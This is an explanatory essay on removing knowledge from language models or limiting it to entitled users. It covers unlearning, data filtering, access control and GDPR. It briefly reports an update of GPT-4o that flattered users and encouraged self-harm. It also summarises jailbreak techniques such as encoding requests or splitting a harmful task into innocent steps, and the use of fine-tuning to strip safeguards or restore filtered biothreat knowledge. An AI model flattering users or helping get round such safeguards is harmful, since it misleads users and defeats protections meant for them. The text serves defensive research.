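# Erasing knowledge from a language model or restricting it to entitled users

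## Where a deployed model's knowledge is held and who can reach it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue text. Its answers to users' questions draw on what it learned in training, which can include information its developer would rather not give everyone, such as a private person's address, laboratory methods useful for making both vaccines and weapons, or a company's salaries. The developer can try to erase this knowledge, so that no user can get it from the model, or restrict it, so that only entitled users can. How hard either is depends a good deal on where the knowledge is held.

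A deployed model can draw on knowledge in its weights or in text supplied with the question. The service around the model (its accounts, filters and logs) usually adds no knowledge, but it can block an answer before it reaches the user.

### The weights

The weights are the numbers that training produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In pre-training, the longest stage, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

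Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model's weights hold after training. A database clerk can find and delete the row containing someone's address, but a file of weights has no such row because the same numbers contribute to many different answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove or change substantially. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, cites earlier critiques that capabilities are also hard to trace to particular training data.

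Fine-tuning follows pre-training and continues the same kind of training on a smaller, more selective dataset. It can add knowledge. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images, or a company might use its internal documents. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate the model's answers and training then favours the kind of answer they rated well.

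Refusal training uses these techniques to teach the model to decline harmful requests. This mainly changes the response, and the knowledge behind it can remain in the weights. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that refusal training, output filters and classifiers all limit what comes out but leave the underlying capability intact. This is usually called suppression.

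Users have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get an answer that the model would normally refuse. Some put the request into Morse code or a language rare in the training data, and others split a harmful task into steps that look innocent one at a time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many leading models now resist most of the published techniques, but people keep finding new ones, and one crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks.

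### The text supplied at run time

A trained model's weights normally don't change when someone asks it a question. The text it receives may be much longer than the question itself. The company running the service often adds instructions, a retrieval program may add passages that look relevant from a document store, and a web search may add whole pages. Developers rely on retrieval and web search to keep answers current without repeating pre-training.

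Knowledge that a retrieval program adds to the prompt is much easier to control than knowledge in the weights, because it still exists as separate documents. The program can check whether the user may read a file before copying any of it into the prompt. Checking afterward is too late, because the model can already repeat the copied text to the user.

Text that a model reads at run time can also supply information that was removed from its weights. Even if a developer removes an address from a model completely, a model with web search can find the address on a web page that is still online and repeat it.

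### The service around the model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications.

Much of a provider's control over its users comes from this outer layer. Accounts tie each request to a customer. Classifiers, which are separate models, check requests or answers and flag those in a forbidden category so that the system can block them. Staff can search logs for patterns of misuse and close the accounts responsible. Classifiers are among the more effective of these tools, but they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

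The outer layer also has evidence about who is asking, whereas the model by itself has only the text of the conversation. A user who writes that she works in a vaccine laboratory may be telling the truth, but anyone can write that. Wybitul regards this as the central weakness of safety methods that infer a user's purpose from the conversation, and proposes that providers look instead at evidence that is hard to fabricate, such as identity checks, institutional affiliations and official certificates.

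All of this assumes that the provider runs the model. In service access, users send text to the provider's computers and receive text back, while the weights stay on those computers. This lets the provider correct mistakes after release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

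An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A developer may publish filters alongside it, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable, since whoever runs the model decides which other programs run with it. Refusal training is held in the weights and is somewhat harder to remove, yet people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and there is no central log of what those copies do. The weights are therefore the only one of the three places that matters to a developer who wants to keep a fact from an open-weight model's users.

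Some arrangements fall in between. Several providers let customers fine-tune a model through the service without seeing the weights, and researchers have used that access to break safeguards.

Open-weight models are also too capable for a developer to treat as a minor concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind the best proprietary models, while Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. Both figures are based on work from 2025 or earlier.

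### Terms from computer security

Deciding who may see what is an old problem in computing, and its vocabulary also suits language models. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a system as a table. Each column stands for an object, which is something that needs protection, such as a file. Each row stands for a party that may want to use objects, and each cell lists what that party may do with that object, such as read or write it. Lampson called the parties "domains", but the common word now is "subject". One glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a subject as the entity that asks to perform an operation on the object. For a language model, the subject is a user, or a program acting for one, and the object is a piece of knowledge.

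A subject's access to an object depends on both authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who somebody is, commonly with a password. Authorisation settles what that person may have, and NIST defines it as the decision to permit or deny a subject access to objects. A provider may have authenticated a customer by checking her passport but have no rule on whether she should receive advice on culturing a virus.

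Lampson gives an example of what makes an identity trustworthy. When process 6389 sends the message 31, 45, 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the first number, and the sender cannot alter it. An account name that the service attaches to a request is like that first number, whereas a claim that the user types into the prompt is part of the message, so the user can write anything there.

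In their classic paper on how to design such protection, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder picture a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. Their principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage when somebody makes a mistake or abuses a position. Roland and colleagues apply the principle to language models, arguing that a deployment should have only the capabilities its users need.

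Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to deny access by default and list the cases in which they permit it. An error in such a list locks out a legitimate user, who complains and gets it fixed. If the list instead names what to forbid, an error lets people in and may go unnoticed. A classifier that blocks flagged requests and passes everything else can fail in the same way.

The picture of walls and doors assumes separate objects, so it fits knowledge held in a model's weights poorly. Saltzer and Schroeder compare information under a single protection to diamonds in one vault, where anybody with the combination can take any of them. An ordinary model's weights are close to such a vault, because everyone who can query the model queries the same store, which holds both virology and recipes.

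### Threat models

Whether a protection is good enough depends on the attacker. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they can access and what they want. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev divides the capabilities into query access and control of the model, the source code or the training data. The goals he lists include learning about a model's training data and circumventing the owner's restrictions on how the model is used.

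Whether a protection is adequate can depend heavily on the attacker, as passwords show. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Saltzer and Schroeder think this might be adequate against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through all of them in under half a second.

They also warn that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. Checking identities at login does not stop an employee with valid credentials from reading what she should not.

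### An address, a science and a payroll

The first example is a private person's home address. A developer collected the web page it appeared on, along with billions of others, and the model can now reproduce the address. Saltzer and Schroeder define privacy as the ability of an individual or organisation to decide whether, when and to whom to release information. By that definition, only the resident may decide who gets the address. A courier or a court may have good reason to know it, but neither needs to get it from a chatbot, so none of the model's users has a legitimate claim to it. The attacker may be a stalker with a free account and no technical skill.

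Specialised virology is different because many people have a claim to the knowledge, including researchers, clinicians and public-health staff. A biosafety certificate is one way for them to show it. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge required to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge required to develop biological weapons. Wybitul gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so might somebody who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system and has split that project into harmless-looking questions. Both would use the same wording, so the question alone can't be used to tell them apart. The attackers range from a novice using a chat interface to a well-equipped group that has downloaded an open-weight model. The stakes were already considerable in 2025, when, as Wybitul reports,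 Götting and colleagues found that frontier models had more tacit knowledge of the field than 94% of expert virologists.

The salary table belongs to a company that gives its staff an internal assistant. Employees are entitled to see different parts of it. Payroll staff need every row, a manager may need her own team's rows, and everyone may see their own. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general example, in which a chief executive and a researcher type the same request and a model that ignores their roles may give both the same reply. Seniority is a rough guide to access at best, since a payroll clerk needs figures that a senior engineer does not.

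Whether database permissions can protect payroll figures depends on how the assistant gets them. If it looks them up in the payroll database when a user asks, the database's own permissions can control who sees them. If the company fine-tuned the model on its personnel files, the figures are in the weights, which have no separate rows to which access can be restricted.

Saltzer and Schroeder already saw a further difficulty with salaries. A company may want to release averages but withhold individual figures, and people can use the averages to work out those figures. Anyone who learns the average pay of a team of ten, and then the average without one member, can calculate what that member earns. The likely attacker is a colleague who is logged in under her own name and entitled to most of what the assistant offers.

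None of the model's users is entitled to the address. Many are entitled to the virology knowledge, but they are hard to identify from their questions. Each row of the salary table has a different set of entitled users. In each case, should the knowledge be erased from the model, or should the model disclose it only to entitled users?

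## Erasing knowledge and restricting it: two definitions

Erasure and restriction differ in who can still get the knowledge, so a definition of either has to refer to users. Let k be a piece of knowledge, U the set of everyone who can send the model a request, and E(k) the set of users entitled to k. E(k) is empty for the home address, contains the approved specialists for virology, and differs from row to row in the salary table.

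### What users can obtain

The simplest definitions look only at answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, call a model ideally unlearned if, for any query, the probability that its answer reveals k is at most a small number ε, and if the model is otherwise about as capable as before. The part about capability is necessary because a model that produces no text at all also reveals nothing. Their definition doesn't distinguish between users. With users added, erasure means:

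- Pr[the answer to user u's query x reveals k] ≤ ε, for every u in U and every x.

Restriction applies the same limit to fewer people and adds an obligation to the others:

- Pr[the answer to user u's query x reveals k] ≤ ε, for every u outside E(k) and every x.
- For every u in E(k), the answers about k are as good as the full model's.

A provider would stay within the limit but fail to meet the obligation if it refused everyone's virology questions or gave approved virologists noticeably vaguer answers.

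The limit applies to a single query, but a stalker can ask more than once. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is about 63%. Anyone who claims that a model meets the definition should therefore state how many attempts the claim allows for.

The definition also has to cover every query, including indirect ones. Kim and colleagues tested indirect queries using facts about invented authors. One fact to forget was that the father of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. Two earlier methods stopped a model from giving that answer when the question named her, but the model still gave it when the question described her as a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. Across indirect questions, those two methods cut leakage by 6.7% and 11.2% relative to the original model, while Kim and colleagues'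 own method cut it by 69.2%. The remaining leakage, almost a third of the original, is still far too much to meet the definition with a small ε.

Users in these definitions are people, although a service can identify only accounts. Someone who logs in with a stolen payroll password is still outside E(k), so the answer they get breaches the restriction even if every check worked as designed.

Somebody also has to decide which answers count as revealing k. This is fairly easy for an address, where the street and number count, as does any description precise enough to find the house, but repeating an address the user has just typed does not. It is much harder for virology. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a request to forget bomb-making might cover only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his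 biography, his books or any discussion of the film adaptations. They regard these choices as policy decisions about how a model should behave, which no training method can settle.

### What the model learned

A model could withhold an address from every user and still store it in its weights. The stricter definition of erasure therefore also compares the model with one that never learned k. Yoon and colleagues think researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to meet this stricter definition. Most papers use the term more loosely.

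Let D be the training data and F the forget set, which in the address example is every document that contains the address. The retain set is D without F. A new model trained from scratch on the retain set would never have seen the address. Exact unlearning starts from the existing model and produces what that retraining would have produced.

Training is partly random, so two runs on identical data give different weights, for instance because the examples came in a different order. Exact unlearning therefore requires that the procedure yield every possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining on the retain set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to August 2026, that matching a retrained model on a finite list of prompts is not enough for exact unlearning.

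Developers can rarely achieve this for a large model, so most researchers use an approximate version. They choose a way to measure the distance between the two distributions, either in the weights or in the answers, and require a distance of at most some tolerance τ. A popular choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much a computation discloses about any one person's data. For every set of possible outcomes, the probability after unlearning may be at most e^α times the probability after retraining, plus a small δ, and the same must hold with the two swapped. If α and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. With α at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. (Papers usually write ε for α, but here ε already stands for the chance of a leak.)

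Removing the documents in F may not remove the fact k. If the developer misses a forum post that repeats the address, the retrained model will have been trained on the address too, so matching that model doesn't show that k has been erased. For virology, it's unclear what F should contain, since a model can put together a dangerous method from many documents that are each harmless.

Making a model behave like a retrained one is also different from keeping k from users. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on this difference. It uses "removal" for taking the effect of chosen training data out of a model, and "suppression" for keeping chosen content out of its outputs. Suppressed information may still come out or influence other answers. Removal gives no guarantee about outputs, because a generative model can produce things that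 weren't in its training data. For example, a model that has learned the format of phone numbers may produce a particular number even after the developer has removed every document containing it.

Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character. The data did include photographs that people had taken at places like Disney World.

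Strict erasure therefore requires both that the chance of revealing k be at most ε for every user and that the model behave like one that never learned k. These conditions can conflict. A model retrained without a payroll clerk's salary can still make a decent guess from her job title, so a model that refuses to guess may leak less than the retrained model but also resemble it less. Yoon and colleagues make this point about benchmark scores, where refusing every question can bring the measured overlap with the right answer close to zero, although a retrained model would have scored higher.

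### Absent or withheld

Suppose one developer retrains a model without the pages that contain the address, and another leaves the weights alone and adds a filter that catches the address in any answer. If the filter never fails, users of both services get the same result, and both services satisfy the definition based on answers. Judged only by answers, erasure is restriction with no entitled users, because when E(k) is empty, what remains of the definition of restriction is identical to the definition of erasure.

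Kim and colleagues' method is a real example of this, and it leaves the original weights unchanged. The model drafts an answer, a search program looks through a database of things to forget for entries that resemble the draft, and a small add-on to the model rewrites the draft if it finds a leak. In the example above, the rewritten answer made the father a chef. This may be a good way to protect the fact, but the service now stores the fact in both the weights and the database. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with filters in general, since a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman, for example, must have learned what Spiderman looks like.

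We therefore also need to ask whether k is absent from what produces the answer or present but withheld. What produces the answer includes the weights that run for this user and any text the service adds to the prompt. This question and the question of who is refused together give four cases.

| | Absent from what produces the answer | Present and withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets k | Erasure in the strict sense: the developer retrains the model without any page that carries the address. | Suppression: the address is still in the weights, and a filter or refusal training blocks it for every user. |
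| Only entitled users get k | Restriction by separation: the assistant receives only those payroll rows that the employee asking may read. | Restriction by a check: one model holds the virology, and the service blocks the answers unless the account has approval. |

In the lower left cell, whether knowledge is absent depends on the user. The salary figures still exist, but an employee who may not see them gets answers from a prompt and weights that don't contain them. A provider could similarly serve the public a model without virology knowledge and approved laboratories a model with it, or store that knowledge in a part of the weights that is usable only with a key. The lower right cell also includes models such as SudoLM, which are trained to answer restricted questions only when the prompt contains a credential.

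In the literature, "unlearning" covers both cells of the upper row. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by what their designers intended. Removal-intended methods aim to eliminate the knowledge from the weights, for example by running the training step in reverse on the forget set. Suppression-intended methods may leave the knowledge in place and instead control the model's behaviour, for example by training it to reply "I don't know". *SoK* also reports findings that many removal-intended methods may work like suppression in practice, so a developer can aim for the upper left cell and end up in the upper right one.

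### Undoing, revoking, trusting and proving

Restriction is easy to undo. If the provider has wrongly locked out a hospital, it can change E(k) and the hospital gets its answers the same day. A developer who has erased k would have to teach it to the model again from documents kept elsewhere. As a rough test, a provider that claims to have erased something but could bring it back by changing a setting has only suppressed it.

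Revocation means removing a person from E(k), for instance when a payroll clerk moves to another department. It only makes sense under restriction, because erasure has no list of entitled people to maintain. It only affects future answers, because the clerk remembers the salaries she has already seen. Revocation also means that the list must be kept up to date. The salary figures may stay the same for a year while the list changes every week, and an outdated list breaks the restriction even if the model has no fault.

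Restriction also requires people to trust more parts of the service. Those who want k kept from outsiders depend on the login, the list of entitled users, the filter or the key, and the staff who can change any of these. They also depend on the entitled users, any of whom could copy an answer and pass it on. After a successful erasure, an attacker who takes over every account and copies the weights still doesn't get k from the model. People then have to trust that the developer erased k properly and from every copy.

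Erasure and restriction are both hard to prove, because each definition includes a claim about all queries. One successful extraction refutes that claim, but no number of failed attempts can establish it. In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the model on a little related data. If the address comes back, that is strong evidence against erasure. It does not refute a claim of restriction in a service whose users can only send text, because restriction does not require removing the knowledge.

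The most convincing evidence of erasure is a record of how the developer made the model. If the developer can show that no document with the address went into training, the model cannot have learned it from the training data. That requires training from scratch, which Bogen and colleagues describe as often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Developers who use cheaper methods have to rely on tests, which often measure something other than erasure. Yoon and colleagues examined four well-known benchmarks. TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, although some later papers use it without that comparison. MUSE makes the comparison for privacy leakage but judges memorised text by whether the model still reproduces it. RWKU and WMDP have no retrained model, so a good score on either is evidence of suppression rather than erasure.

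Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Imperative*, separate evaluation, which measures how well a method worked, from verification, which certifies the result with a bounded guarantee. They found no widely accepted standard for measuring, verifying or guaranteeing unlearning in language models. Xu and colleagues have since proposed a demanding standard. A claim passes only if the remaining influence of k is below a stated threshold on every route by which k could come out, under every attack tested and at every later time tested. The model must also stay useful, and its other answers must change little. If a required test is missing, the claim counts as unsupported, even if all the other tests went well.

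### A key that the provider keeps, and a key that it destroys

Suppose the provider encrypts the part of a model that holds k, doesn't use it to serve anyone, and keeps the key in a safe. No customer can get k, so if U includes only customers, the arrangement meets the definition of erasure. But the provider's staff can open the safe, a thief could break into it, and a court could order it opened. If U includes everyone who could operate the model, E(k) contains whoever holds the key, and the arrangement is a restriction. Restriction seems the better description, since whoever holds the key can choose to restore the knowledge.

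If the provider destroys the key, the encrypted data is still on the disk, but nobody can read it. Computer security has long treated this as a form of deletion, called cryptographic erase. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current US guidance on disposing of stored data, defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The data can physically remain as long as it is out of reach for an attacker of a stated strength, which is loosely similar to requiring a small ε.

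The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-88*, a compliance vendor's summary of the 2014 edition, lists three conditions for the method: strong encryption, encryption of the data from when they are first written (or a later rewriting of all of them in encrypted form), and destruction of every copy of the key, including backups and any copy held by a third party for safekeeping. The 2025 edition replaced the 2014 text. According to NIST (2025), it adds guidance on destroying keys and clarifies when it may be acceptable to rely on keys that somebody else manages.

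These conditions fit a salary table well. If a company encrypts each employee's row under its own key, it can make one row unreadable in the database and all its backups by destroying that key. The conditions don't fit ordinary model weights well, because encrypting the whole file and destroying the key would erase everything else the model can do along with the address. To erase only k, the developer would need to store it only in a separate encrypted part and prevent it from ever influencing the unencrypted weights during training. This is equivalent to encrypting from the first write, and it has to be arranged before training.

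### Copies that survive

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from earlier in training or from earlier releases. If a developer removes the address from the deployed model but leaves last year's checkpoint on a server, no user can get the address today. Users will be able to get it again if the developer returns to the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The web page may also still be in the training data, in which case the next model will learn the address again.

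Anyone claiming erasure therefore has to specify which copies are covered and for how long. Xu and colleagues treat the deployed system as a set of connected parts, including models, search indexes, caches and the memories of AI agents, and they hold that anything from which k could be restored must also be erased. They also distinguish the copies an operator is responsible for from those it can inspect and change. When another company confirms that it has deleted its copy, the operator still hasn't verified the deletion. Every downloaded copy of an open-weight model is also outside the developer's control.

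A surviving checkpoint matters much less for restriction than for erasure, because the provider intends to keep k and only has to guard the old copy as carefully as the current one.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Removing a fact from a model doesn't remove the other information from which the model can infer it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should still be allowed to say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Bogen and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which a developer retrains a model without any data about a particular person, but the model has learned from the data of similar people who agreed to its use. When a user enters the person's address and demographic details, the model infers something about her health.

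The retrained model meets one half of the strict definition, since it never saw her data and behaves accordingly. It fails the other half because it still reveals k, or at least a good guess at it. Retraining may be enough if she objected to the company using her records without permission, but not if she wanted her illness to stay private. Preventing the inference would require erasing some of the other data too, and for some subjects a great deal of it. For example, Bogen and colleagues note that formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from a high school chemistry curriculum.

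Conversely, a model can lose the original text but keep an ability derived from it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and now has to unlearn them. After unlearning, the model no longer answers the questions in that collection, but it may still solve other hard problems better because it was trained on those solutions. Under the retraining definition, the developer has to remove that improvement too, unless a model trained on the remaining data would have the same ability.

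Deduction causes a different problem for restriction: it can make a policy contradict itself. If facts p and q together imply k, anyone entitled to both can deduce k, even if she is not in E(k). The averages in the salary table are an example. For those outside E(k) who are entitled to both facts, the company has to add them to E(k), withhold p or q from them, or accept that the restriction doesn't hold. Even then, two colleagues who are each entitled to one of the facts can deduce k by sharing them.

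### Delisting in some countries

*Google v CNIL* (case C-507/17), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2019, is about restriction by location. A person in the EU can ask a search engine to stop showing certain links in searches for her name. CNIL, the French data protection authority, wanted Google to remove such links from all versions of its search engine worldwide. The court held that EU law did not require this. According to Bogen and colleagues, Google had to remove the links from the versions for all the member states and, where necessary, take measures to prevent or, "at the very least, seriously discourage" people searching from a member state from reaching them.

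Here, k is the association between a name and a page, and E(k) is everyone who searches from outside the EU. The credential is the user's apparent location, which is weak evidence because a user in Lyon can route her traffic through New York. The court's wording allows for some of this, so ε can be above zero. Google also keeps the link in its index, so what people commonly call the right to be forgotten belongs in the lower right cell of the table, with knowledge that is present but withheld from some people.

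The users in E(k) have no special need for the link either. They get it because EU law has territorial limits. A chatbot that withheld a home address only from users in Europe would follow the same pattern, and it would do little to protect a resident whose stalker lives outside Europe.

### Erasure and restriction in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has separate articles for erasure and restriction, but its terms don't exactly match the technical ones. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Ren and colleagues list three grounds: the data is no longer necessary, the company processed it unlawfully, or the person has withdrawn consent. A company that made the data public must also take reasonable technical steps to tell others who are processing it about the request. The right has exceptions, including some for legal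 obligations and research. Researchers on unlearning often assume that Article 17 covers trained models as well as training data, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still very much up for debate.

Article 18 gives a right to "restriction of processing", which works as a temporary hold. A person can ask for it while a company checks a claim that her data is inaccurate or considers her objection to its use. She can also ask for it instead of erasure when the processing was unlawful, or when the company no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim. The company may then store the data, but may use it in other ways only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect somebody else's rights, or for important public interests.

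Both kinds of restriction keep the data and limit what happens to it. Article 18 limits the purposes for which the data can be used, usually until a dispute is over, whereas technical restriction limits who can get the knowledge, so that it stays available to entitled users. Suppose a resident complains that a model gives a wrong home address for her and asks for restriction while the provider checks. If the provider blocks the answer for everybody, the result looks like suppression. If it keeps giving the address to verified couriers, it is restricting the knowledge in the technical sense but probably not complying with Article 18.

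Whether these rights apply to a model's weights depends partly on whether the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, considered this question at the Irish authority's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects, even if nobody designed the model to disclose it. A model whose purpose is to provide data about people in the training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. The authorities have to decide case by case whether other models are.

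The test for anonymity has two parts, which resemble the two questions behind the table. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of getting it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. An authority has to consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the company has to supply the evidence. Refusal training might help with ordinary queries, but people can fine-tune it away, so an open-weight model that relies on it would have trouble meeting the test.

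A company can gain a good deal from meeting it. According to the EDPB, the GDPR would not apply to running an unlawfully trained model if the developer has since made it anonymous and running it involves no personal data. The earlier violation should then not affect that use. If personal data remains in the model, the authorities have to assess how the violation affects later use by the same company. Another company that deploys the model should first have checked appropriately that its developer did not train it unlawfully. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, notes that the authorities' options include fines, temporary limitations and orders to erase unlawfully processed data.

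## How knowledge is erased from a model, and how well it stays erased

A developer can erase knowledge before training, by filtering out the documents that contain it, or afterwards, by changing the trained model's weights, which is called unlearning. Filtered models have resisted testers' attempts to restore the knowledge much better than unlearned models have, but filtering requires training from scratch. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that training Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, took about 1.7 million GPU-hours. That is about ten weeks on a thousand GPUs, so developers will not retrain a model each time someone asks them to remove an address.

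### Filtering the training data

In the simplest version of data filtering, a classifier scores every document by how likely it is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, drops every document that scores above it, and trains the model on the rest. A lower threshold removes more harmful documents but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic tried filtering material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of classifier, ranging from a search for suspicious names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions on what to flag. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on harmful and harmless examples written by a model. Sonnet did best but was too expensive to run on the entire training set, so they chose a much smaller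 model, fine-tuned for the task, that did nearly as well.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. They measured harmful knowledge with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a stand-in for knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon, and left out the most sensitive questions.

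With the filtering threshold at 0.939, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the accuracy above 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. That margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

The correction for guessing is reasonable, but the result is modest. The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, which was small to begin with. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose. They left to future work the question of whether fine-tuning would bring the harmful knowledge back.

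That question matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) focused on it in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered for biology only, in two steps. A program first searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed those with fewer than two, which made up more than 90% of the data. A small classifier then checked the rest, and could keep a page advising people to cover their coughs while removing one on how to create a pathogen. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

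They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the strong filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pre-training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage. For the weak filter, they used the classifier in the final stage and removed only about 5% of the documents there. Both filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored close to chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the biology that was filtered out.

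O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still substantially resisted the training. Safeguards added after training had generally failed within several hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the testers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

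Ten thousand steps is still not many, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, and point out that WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy, cost over $200,000 to make. They add that researchers don't understand well how the effort put into a dangerous dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

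The filtered models could still use the material when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular paper's abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the testers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model. The experiments were limited to models that were small by current standards and not trained as chat assistants, and to multiple-choice questions and similar tests.

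Results on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge suggest that filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, meaning roughly that a developer would need 7,000 times the computing power to reach the same performance on that text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also trained the model against medical text during pre-training. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to an unfiltered model's performance, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as for a model that had only been filtered.

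Developers also filter out personal data, such as the home address. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sensitive personal information from all the pre-training data. They also removed duplicate passages, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in its training data.

### What unlearning methods optimise

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model on two datasets at once, and minimise a sum of two terms:

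- L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain term rises as the model gets worse on everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The full retain set is nearly all of the training data, so developers use a sample or a substitute such as Wikipedia articles. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

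Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, which lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A developer would use it to raise the loss on the page with the address until the model no longer gave that house number a high probability after that name. The loss has no upper limit, so the training keeps changing the model long after it has erased the address. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) saw the loss on harmful examples rise above 60 after about 200 batches while the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches it produced nonsense, even for normal questions.

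Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the pressure as the text becomes less likely. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The forget term is

- L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set

where β controls how quickly the pressure fades. At the start r is 1, and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β at 1, once the text is a hundred times less likely than before, the push is only about 2% as strong. The term can't fall below zero, so the training is much less likely to wreck the model.

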